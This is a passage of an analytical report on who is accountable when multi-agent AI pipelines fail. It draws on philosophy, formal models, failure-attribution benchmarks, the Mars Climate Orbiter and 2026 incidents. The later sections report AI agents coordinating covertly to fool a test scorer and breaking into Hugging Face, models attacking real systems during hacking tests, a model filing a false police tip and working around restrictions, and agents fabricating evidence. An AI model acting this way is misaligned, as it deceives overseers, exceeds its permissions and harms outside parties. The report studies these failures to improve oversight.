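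The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator can't predict its behavior even in principle, so it would be unfair to blame them. The insurer's agents may not learn while they work, but their teams still can't fully predict what a language model will do with an unusual receipt.

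A pipeline built by several teams can have both the problem of many hands and Matthias's responsibility gap. The first can arise among teams of human clerks without any machine, and the second can arise when a single team runs one unpredictable agent.

### Assigning the duty in advance

Some philosophers think these gaps are less serious than they look. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), Königs doubts that the gaps are a real problem, and Tigard shifts attention from who deserves blame to who should put things right. A company can act on Tigard's idea by deciding in advance who must answer for each kind of harm. Reid and colleagues likewise suggest attaching accountability to roles chosen beforehand, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions, so that nobody has to find one decisive actor afterwards. We already do something similar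 with dogs, whose owners may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted.

How well assigning a duty works depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, also in that summary, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Assigning a duty helps most with the last two, because someone then has to explain harm to the public and someone has the job of preventing it. It doesn't make that person culpable for something they couldn't have foreseen.

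Making one person responsible can also go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The insurer could close every gap on paper by making one junior claims handler answer for all payouts, but that wouldn't improve its oversight.

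So it matters whether the person with the duty could actually have done anything.

### A chain in which nobody could have prevented the harm

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, turn this question into a precise test. They consider people or machines that each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. One of them is responsible for a bad outcome if they had some option that would have *guaranteed* its prevention, whatever those after them did. In symbols, the bad outcome happened and yet, given the choices already made,

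∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here vᵢ is participant i's choice, and γ means that the outcome is acceptable. The formula means that participant i had a choice that would have led to an acceptable outcome, whatever choices came later.

In the case of the insurer's blank amounts, suppose team B first decides whether its document agent will mark the amounts it has guessed. Team C then decides whether its fraud agent will treat marked amounts as suspicious. A doubtful claim goes to a human reviewer only if team B adds the marks and team C uses them.

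| Team B | Team C | Doubtful claim | Who could have guaranteed a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks guesses | Uses marks | Reviewed | (No harm) |
| Marks guesses | Ignores marks | Paid without review | Team C |
| Doesn't mark guesses | Uses marks | Paid without review | Nobody |
| Doesn't mark guesses | Ignores marks | Paid without review | Nobody |

In the last two rows, both agents have owners, but neither owner meets the test. Team B couldn't have guaranteed a review because team C might have ignored any marks, and team C couldn't have guaranteed one because there were no marks to use.

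Jiang and Naumov give a more serious example with the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither was responsible by this test, whichever of them decided first.

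Many people will feel that the board is responsible, and under one test it is, because people are responsible if their choice made the bad outcome certain. The board's refusal did that, and so did Team B's choice not to mark guesses. So whether the insurer has a responsibility gap here depends partly on the definition. The stricter test, which measures who had the power to prevent harm rather than who was at fault, can also give odd results. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry that is too heavy to stop hits the car from behind. Under the stricter test, the driver who braked is responsible, because driving on would have prevented the crash, and the lorry driver is not.

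Knowing who has power is still useful for designing oversight. The gap in the table disappears if one person makes both choices, since that person could have guaranteed a review. It also disappears if team E chooses last and can hold any payout. Team E would then be responsible whenever a doubtful claim got through. In the second row, team C would be responsible as well. Jiang and Naumov call this shared responsibility *diffusion* and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame" in which each party blames the other.

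A company could check a small pipeline for such gaps by hand. Five teams with two options each have 32 possible combinations of choices, but 30 teams have more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete when a formula replaces the full table of combinations, which means it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. An efficient method that works for every large system is therefore unlikely to exist, though particular systems may be easy to check.

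The test also doesn't account for what anyone knows, so Team E counts as responsible for a bad payout even if it could not have known that the amount was a guess.

### Approving more than anyone can understand

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, add that missing condition. They say that responsibility for a decision requires two things in the same person or body. One is authority, the formal right to make the decision. The other is capacity, which means being able to work out, in the time available, what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists if the decision happened and nobody had both:

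Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

The main concern is speed. A reviewer can understand each decision if decisions needing approval arrive no faster than a person can properly examine them. If they arrive far faster, the reviewer still signs but mostly relies on signals such as a green tick from an automated check.

Suppose the insurer's agents propose 400 payouts a day and one reviewer can properly examine 60. In an eight-hour day, that allows eight minutes per examination, whereas reviewing all 400 would leave 72 seconds for each. If the reviewer examines 60 and approves the rest unexamined, 340 payouts (85%) will carry the reviewer's name though no one has understood them. If four of each day's 400 payouts are wrong and the reviewer picks 60 at random, the reviewer will examine, on average, about three of the 20 wrong payouts in a five-day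 week. The insurer would need seven reviewers to examine every payout properly.

The log would show 400 identical approvals. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that such records look the same whether an approval was considered or reflexive. An investigator might conclude that the reviewer was responsible for all 400, which would put the reviewer in Elish's moral crumple zone.

This argument is convincing up to a point. Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that once G/H passes some threshold, real review stops altogether rather than declining gradually. The example suggests otherwise, because a disciplined reviewer can still examine 60 payouts. Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate the threshold and say their argument requires only that one exists, so a company can't use their model to tell when it is in danger.

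They also argue that adding automated checks makes matters worse, because reviewers then read the results of the checks instead of the work. This is plausible, because people tend to trust automated signals too much. But checks can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. If reliable checks could settle 340 simple claims under an agreed policy, one reviewer could examine the other 60 properly. The claim that more checks always widen the gap depends on the assumption that a person must approve every decision individually.

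The paper's "case study" provides little evidence either way, because it consists of short pieces of illustrative code. In one, an orchestrator counts a job as complete if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks are open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. In another, a program accepts an agent's work without running any tests if the agent's report contains "tests: pass". Romanchuk and Bondar describe the examples as schematic and say that their conclusion doesn't need empirical validation. The code shows how a company could build a system in which nobody checks the work, but not that any company has done so, and even one real case wouldn't tell us how common the problem is.

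Some other evidence suggests that the pattern is real. Romanchuk and Bondar mention a 2025 study by Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, who had already used the phrase "responsibility vacuum" for the fragmented monitoring of AI in healthcare. Gao and colleagues found that most newcomers' AI-assisted code went in without comment from another person, which also fits the pattern but doesn't show that reviewers were overloaded.

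The definition of capacity is more useful for understanding team boundaries than the argument about speed. Capacity requires time, access to the underlying material, and enough knowledge to interpret it. A reviewer on team D might have all day to look at one payout and still not know that the document agent had started guessing. Adding reviewers would fix a shortage of time, but it wouldn't fix this problem unless some of them knew how team B's agent worked.

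Romanchuk and Bondar see three solutions. A company can slow the agents down, make someone answerable for whole batches of decisions, or openly let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organization. The second seems the most practical for the insurer. A manager answerable for a week's payouts doesn't need to understand each one, but does need to notice that the share going to review has fallen.

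### A theorem about dividing the blame

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further and try to prove that in some systems responsibility cannot be divided fairly among individuals. They give each participant, human or machine, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who causally contributed get a share |
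| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share is larger than some minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. Suppose the insurer's reviewer corrects some payouts and the fraud agent adapts to the corrections. Influence then runs from the fraud agent to the payment agent, to the reviewer, and back to the fraud agent. Some outcomes depend only on how these three respond to one another, so by the first axiom the three must share all of the responsibility for those outcomes.

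Each AI agent in the loop has a *compound autonomy*. This is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that, under their assumptions, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most

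n(1 − Λ)

Each of the n participants can take at most 1 − Λ of the responsibility, so their shares cannot add up to 1 if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold is called the "accountability horizon". For the insurer's loop of three, it is about 0.67. If Λ were 0.72, each participant could take at most 0.28 of the responsibility, for a total of 0.84, and nobody would be responsible for the remaining 16%.

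The algebra is simple, so the result depends on the axioms and the definition of autonomy. The smallest possible loop has two members and a threshold of 0.5. Λ is a product of two numbers no larger than 1, so to exceed that threshold, more than half of each agent's actions would have to fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and an insurer would presumably have switched such an agent off.

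The foreseeability bound is the hardest axiom to accept. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on a given trip, and does. Under this axiom, the driver's share of responsibility is at most 0.001. Most of us would say the driver is fully responsible, because even a small chance of killing someone was reason enough not to drive. Organizations usually judge responsibility the same way, by asking what someone *should* have guarded against.

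The same example suggests that the axioms can conflict even without a loop or an autonomous agent. If five people could each foresee a rare harm with a probability of 1%, their shares of responsibility add up to at most 5%. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists in one-way systems, but their construction needs the participants' foresight to add up to at least 100%, and for rare harms it often won't.

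Real organizations don't follow the other axioms closely either. Managers routinely answer for what their staff do, which fits attributability poorly unless we count a failure to supervise as a cause. Most companies would claim to satisfy non-vacuity, but some in the survey that Help Net Security described couldn't identify an owner for their agents' access. Completeness is also unusual, because few organizations divide responsibility into fractions. Courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, as Tibebu and Shemtaga mention, and investigators sometimes conclude that an accident was nobody's fault.

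Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and every one behaved as predicted. As they say, this checks that the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real companies. In their worked examples, a hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67.

The insurer's pipeline runs one way, from intake to payment, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. But Jiang and Naumov's test finds a gap in this kind of one-way chain. The two papers reach different results because one is based on who could have guaranteed a better outcome and the other on how well each participant could foresee it. A company would be wrong to stop worrying about its handoffs because it read that "one-way systems are always governable."

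### Who caused it, and who authorized it?

The arguments so far assume that we know what happened, but after a real failure someone has to find out. Reid and colleagues distinguish two tasks that investigators can easily confuse. *Causal attribution* means identifying which agent caused the outcome, and *principal attribution* means identifying which person or organization the agent was acting for. The insurer could establish that the document agent's guess led to a bad payout without knowing who had approved the change to guessing, or it could know who approved every agent but not which one went wrong.

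They describe three ways in which causal attribution can fail:

- The record is incomplete or scattered, so nobody can reconstruct the chain of events.
- The record is complete, but it is hard to tell which step was decisive.
- No step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Better record-keeping can help with the first two. In the third case, they say, we can only attribute the outcome to the whole set of agents that took part.

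Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons. Agents may share an account, an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it was doing, or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to an accountable person. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can fix all of these problems. The survey described by Help Net Security found that shared accounts are common.

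Scattered records are the problem most likely to follow team boundaries. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives an example close to the insurer's business. A model gives a transaction a fraud score of 0.72, and a separate rule sends only scores of 0.75 or more to review. The transaction goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. To find out why, an investigator needs to know whether the score was wrong, the threshold was wrong for this type of transaction, or the two were mismatched. But different systems may have logged the score and the rule, in different formats, and may keep their records for different lengths of time. If team C owned the score and team D owned the threshold, each could show that its own part had worked as intended.

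Solozobov also compares how fully different kinds of systems could fill in a six-part record of a decision, which includes its context and the logic behind it. A system of fixed rules could fully supply five of the parts, and a system of AI agents could supply none. This is one researcher's assessment using their own framework, not a measurement of real systems, but it is believable that agents would leave a less complete record. An investigator can rerun a fixed rule and get the same answer from the same input, but an agent may answer differently, and part of its reasoning may be in another agent's log.

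Reid and colleagues consider attribution manageable if one organization governs all the agents, but they say an "organization" can be any unit with its own authority, including a single team. If the insurer's five teams keep separate logs and no one can demand all of them, an investigation inside the insurer may be nearly as hard as one across five companies.

### Can a model find the agent at fault?

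Records of multi-agent runs are long, so researchers have tried asking a language model to identify from them which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on Who&When, a standard collection of failed runs. The short runs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

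| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

At best, a model named the right agent in about four out of five long runs and the right step in about two out of five. That is accurate enough to show an engineer where to look first, but not to decide who should be held responsible for a loss. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 long runs, and each one changes a score by 3.6 points. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

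Some of the difficulty may be in getting the model to report the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models, and the classifiers usually located the faulty step much more often than the models did when asked. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best method of asking. They didn't test this on the large commercial models, whose internals they couldn't inspect.

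An incomplete record also makes it harder to identify which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with full details, including what each agent received and how the system was set up. With the full record, an AI investigator named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. (These tests used older models, which also knew the correct answer to the original task.) An investigator who had the documents that team B's agent sent, but not the instructions it worked from, would be in a similar position. This is an analogy, because the study removed types of information rather than the records of particular teams.

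Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step shows how much attribution depends on assigned duties. If an agent makes a mistake that a later agent has the job of catching, they blame the later agent for missing it. Suppose the document agent guesses an amount wrongly and the fraud agent doesn't catch it. The fraud agent is at fault if its role includes checking amounts, but otherwise the document agent is, even though the events are the same. So a company can't always wait until something goes wrong to work out who should have been checking, because which agent's mistake was decisive may depend on who had that job.

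Experts don't fully agree on which agent caused a failure or at which step. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labeling, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that models look worse than they are because most tests accept only one. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this disagreement. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but such a collection can't include harms that arise from many reasonable actions, because every case contains an inserted error.

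A small model trained for the task can outperform larger ones. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, repeatedly adapted a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the software around it to each other. The resulting system identified the right agent more often than Qwen3.8-Max on Who&When Pro, by 4.4 percentage points, and more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the runs that Chen and colleagues collected, by 14.2 points.

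### What one team would still face

Suppose the insurer merged its five teams into one, with a single manager and a shared log. The gap over marking guesses would close if the manager decided both whether to add the marks and whether to use them, but it would return if two engineers on the merged team made those choices separately. The gap depends on how the company divides decisions, and team boundaries are only the most visible division. The shared log would also make it much easier to reconstruct how a score and a threshold had combined, and a reviewer would be more likely to know, or to hear in conversation, that the document agent had started guessing.

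Other gaps would remain. The agents would still propose 400 payouts a day, and the reviewer could examine only 60. The team still couldn't predict everything its language models would do, which was Matthias's original point. Some harms would still come from many reasonable actions, with no decisive step to find. When there was a decisive step, it would sometimes be hard to find. Chen and colleagues included a coding system with only one agent, treating its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. The investigator found the right component 64% of the time and the right step 30% of the time, about as well as it did on the systems with several agents.

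Shared accounts can occur within one team as well as across several, since one team can easily run five agents under one login. But it is probably easier to guess whose agent did something when there is only one team to ask.

An insurer could use an organization chart to find decisions split between teams, scattered records and reviewers who lack another team's knowledge. To find overloaded reviewers or unpredictable models, which the chart wouldn't show, the insurer would have to count the decisions each person approves and test how the agents behave together.

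## What do real incidents show about team boundaries?

None of the experiments with AI agents varied which team built which agent. Real failures involve real teams, but they are useful here only if someone investigated what those teams did. NASA did so after losing the Mars Climate Orbiter, which reached Mars in September 1999 and flew too low to survive.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, a contractor in Denver, built the spacecraft and operated it from day to day. The orbiter steadied itself with flywheels and regularly fired small thrusters to stop them from spinning too fast. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to estimate the orbiter's path.

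According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave each push in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so

actual push = 4.45 × push in the navigators' calculations

If the file listed a push of 10, for example, the thrusters had delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigators' software counted only 10. Each error was small, but they added up over nine months. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest, but it came within about 57 km. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 km.

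JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, an early announcement, explained that one team had used English units and the other metric. The teams had a written file specification that required metric units, although the announcement makes it sound as though they had never agreed on units. The ground software didn't follow the specification, but the software on the spacecraft did the same calculation correctly. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

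For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers noticed these problems and fixed them. The wrong units were harder to spot because the files still contained valid numbers, as with the insurer's guessed amounts.

### Five months of warnings

The navigators could tell something was wrong within a week of starting to use the corrected files in April 1999. They tried to resolve it by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for anomalies, and the board thought this contributed to the problem going unresolved.

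The navigators also knew less about the spacecraft than they needed to. They had joined shortly before launch and missed the main design reviews. They assumed the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. They didn't know that the orbiter was sending Earth its own figures for each thruster firing, which they could have compared with their tracking data. Engineers had also dropped a daily flip of the spacecraft meant to limit the load on the flywheels, and no one told the navigators. Without the flip, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

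In the week before arrival, the navigators' estimate of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 km. An hour before arrival, it was as low as 110 km. The staff discussed an emergency maneuver to raise the path, but they had not prepared one, and the schedule already loaded on the spacecraft left no time for it.

Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the error was found two days later. This suggests that an earlier conversation could have saved the orbiter, though people probably also looked much harder once they had a loss to explain.

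The two sides did talk. While the files were unusable, the contractor emailed the navigators whenever the thrusters were firing, so the interface was matched by the test of direct communication. But the teams also needed to discuss what the numbers meant, and someone needed to check the file against the specification. The board found that the project had not finished checking its ground interfaces, or had not checked them rigorously enough. The case therefore looks more like an unowned interface than an unmatched one, although JPL was responsible for the project's systems engineering and so arguably owned the interface on paper.

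The board named eight contributing causes:

- Nobody detected the errors in modeling the orbiter's changes of speed.
- The navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
- The team didn't carry out the emergency maneuver.
- Systems engineering didn't handle the transition from development to operations well.
- Parts of the project communicated poorly.
- There were too few navigators.
- Training was inadequate.
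- Testing didn't adequately cover the ground software.

Only one of these is explicitly about communication, though the second and fourth also involve knowledge that one group had and another lacked. Staffing may have mattered just as much. The operations project was running three missions at once, and the orbiter had one navigator plus the head of the navigation team. A navigator with too little time might have missed the error even if Lockheed Martin's engineers had worked next door. The board also chose causes that could affect the next mission, the Mars Polar Lander, so its list doesn't rank the causes by how much they contributed to the orbiter's loss.

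Like the two interfaces that Pratt & Whitney's engine teams missed, the orbiter is useful because investigators could say which connection failed and what the people on each side knew. It suggests four questions to ask about other incidents:

1. Did the failure cross a boundary between teams or companies?
2. Who could see it?
3. Who had the authority to stop it?
4. How long did it go unnoticed?

The last question can have two answers, because the navigators noticed a symptom within a week, but nobody found the cause for between five and six months.

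### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work without access to the internet or the other agents.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

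Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In Vaid's experiments, cheating also spread through faulty tasks and a shared record.

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the attack, as the technical report shows.

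| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to the test and found that agents were using a message board | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
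| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI connected the two incidents and stopped the tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI recognized its part about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. By then, roughly eight weeks had passed since someone at OpenAI first saw an agent using a message board.

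The on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27. But OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or why communication between agents mattered. The information hadn't reached the people who needed it, much as the navigators' concerns never properly reached the orbiter's managers.

This could have been a failure between teams, a poor handover between shifts, or a failure to pass information up within a single team. OpenAI's report leaves out which team noticed the problem in May, how the teams divided their work, and whom the on-call staff advised. METR's investigation doesn't cover these details because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but that it considered the risk of discouraging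 companies from inviting outside investigators when making some judgment calls.

How the agents were organized is much better documented than how the people who built them were. METR describes one agent that made about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It also describes agents developing conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. None of this shows how OpenAI's staff divided responsibility for watching the agents.

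The incident crossed company boundaries, because agents running at OpenAI damaged Hugging Face. It is less useful as a test of whether divisions between builders cause failures, because OpenAI ran all the agents and they weren't linked in a planned pipeline. The agents created the message board themselves, so a dependency grid drawn beforehand would not have included it. But the grid could have included the shared service, and someone could then have asked whose job it was to watch what agents wrote there.

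### What OpenAI centralized

OpenAI's changes address authority more directly than team boundaries. Its technical report says recognizing this kind of behavior may take expertise from alignment, safety, security and training teams. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause an activity, isolate a system or notify outsiders. This suggests it was less clear before who had this authority, but the report doesn't describe the old arrangements in enough detail to be sure.

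OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job at the company in which a model produces output. The system can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop output if it goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before the model moves to the next stage.

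On June 27, the on-call staff looked at the activity and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI stopped it 23 days later. Cutting the time between decision and halt to 35 seconds would not have shortened this delay, because a halt can begin only after someone decides to stop the test.

Another change seems more relevant. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing is therefore the default, which helps even if nobody on duty fully understands what the agents are doing. The rule applies only if the alert is rated severe enough. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment, made when it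 already knew what to look for.

The reviews between stages probably wouldn't have prevented this incident, because most of the damage happened during research and came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The reforms also don't show that team boundaries caused the problem, since a company might well centralize control after any serious failure.

### Anthropic and its testing partner

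A misunderstanding between two companies caused a similar incident at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models compromised systems belonging to three organizations during hacking tests that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic said the misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet.

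The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases it covers came from tests built by the same partner, and quotes Anthropic as blaming a "misconfiguration." The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

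The hacking test is the closest parallel to the orbiter, because in both cases a written statement described an interface incorrectly. The navigators acted on a specification that said the file used metric units, and the models acted on instructions that said they had no internet access. But the navigators soon had evidence that something was wrong, whereas a model in a hacking test might expect a simulated company to look real.

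"Misunderstanding" could describe two different problems. Each company may have assumed that the other was checking the connection, so nobody owned the interface. A named owner would help with that. Or the companies may have understood differently whether the tests should have internet access at all. An owner with the wrong requirement could then have approved the setup, so the companies would need to discuss the requirement itself.

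The cases came to light when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed what had happened at Hugging Face. Records of the runs existed, but another company's incident seems to have prompted Anthropic to examine them.

### A false tip to the police

Another incident had no obvious boundary between builders. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

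The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed and how much came after. This matters for oversight because better monitoring would shorten the first part, while a clearer duty to notify outsiders would shorten the second.

A safeguard on one side of an interface can hide a fault from the people on the other side. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so it did no apparent harm to the investigation. But no detective saw the tip either, and a detective's complaint might have alerted Anthropic much sooner.

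Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped first. The company said that most of the behavior in its October report was a kind of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation covers the model's behavior but not which staff chose the websites, gave the model access to them or were responsible for monitoring it, so we can't say whether a division between teams played any part.

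Because the pages were chosen at random, Anthropic couldn't realistically have discussed each interface with the website's owner in advance. Only Anthropic could have taken responsibility for these interfaces, for example by blocking form submissions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The check should help with the kind of misconfiguration that occurred in the tests with Irregular. It might not have caught the false tip, because the model was supposed to be using real web pages.

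### Why incidents can't give a rate

People often cite the orbiter because it is the clearest example of a failure between two organizations. To know whether unmatched interfaces are more dangerous, we would also need to know how many there are and how many cause no trouble.

In this invented example, a company with 1,000 interfaces has ten failures at ten different interfaces, eight of which are unmatched. The table shows what the same ten failures would mean in three companies.

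| Unmatched interfaces | Matched interfaces | Unmatched that failed | Matched that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 8/400 (2.0%) | 2/600 (0.3%) |
| 800 | 200 | 8/800 (1.0%) | 2/200 (1.0%) |
| 900 | 100 | 8/900 (0.9%) | 2/100 (2.0%) |

The three companies could have identical incident reports even though unmatched interfaces, where the teams don't talk, are six times as likely to fail as matched ones in the first company, equally likely in the second, and less than half as likely in the third.

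Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and 481 million transcripts, but neither figure is a count of connections between teams or companies, so dividing the number of incidents by either one wouldn't give a failure rate for those connections.

Hindsight creates another difficulty. Most large projects have some poor communication, so investigators who know that a project failed can nearly always find it. The operations project that lost the orbiter was also running Mars Global Surveyor, which was still orbiting Mars, and thin staffing presumably affected both missions. Comparing the two might show which of the eight contributing causes were unusual and which were normal working conditions.

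The worst oversight gaps may also never appear in a collection of incidents. NASA investigated because a spacecraft had disappeared, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems. But if the insurer's fraud scores drifted down and it paid slightly too many claims for a year, there might be no single event to investigate. A company that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if the careful company has better oversight.

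The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would mainly ask what motives drove an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. To test the fault claim, they would also have to record which teams built and ran each part, who was watching the connection and who could have stopped it. They would need the same information about a sample of connections that didn't fail. The incident reports that some American states now require won't cover those connections.

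## How can unowned connections be found and assigned?

A company can look for connections between agents that nobody owns before an incident occurs. Sosa and colleagues studied Pratt & Whitney's engine in four steps that would also work for agents, with some changes. They listed which parts depend on which, surveyed the teams about their contact with one another, compared the two sets of results, and examined the mismatches. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of AI agents, but the invented insurer shows what one would involve.

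### Listing what depends on what

Design experts listed the engine's dependencies. The insurer could also start with its experts and their diagrams, but a diagram shows only planned connections. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link, including a shared folder. So the insurer should also check its logs for what the agents sent and read, and its permissions for what else they could send and read.

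Suppose the insurer's diagram shows seven dependencies: the links along a claim's path and the orchestrator's links to the other four agents. The logs show an eighth, because the intake agent sends payment details straight to the payment agent. The permissions show that the payment agent can also open the folder where the document agent saves receipts, though it never has. The insurer can withdraw that permission, which takes less work than finding an owner for a connection it doesn't need.

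Shared files are easy to overlook as connections between agents, and a grid that lists only messages would leave them out. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

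Message logs also don't show how the receiving agent interprets them. Reid and colleagues suggest recording both each agent's input and what the agent inferred from it. For the fraud agent, such a record might show that it treats a blank amount as a warning sign. This would be useful but incomplete evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

### Asking who talks to whom

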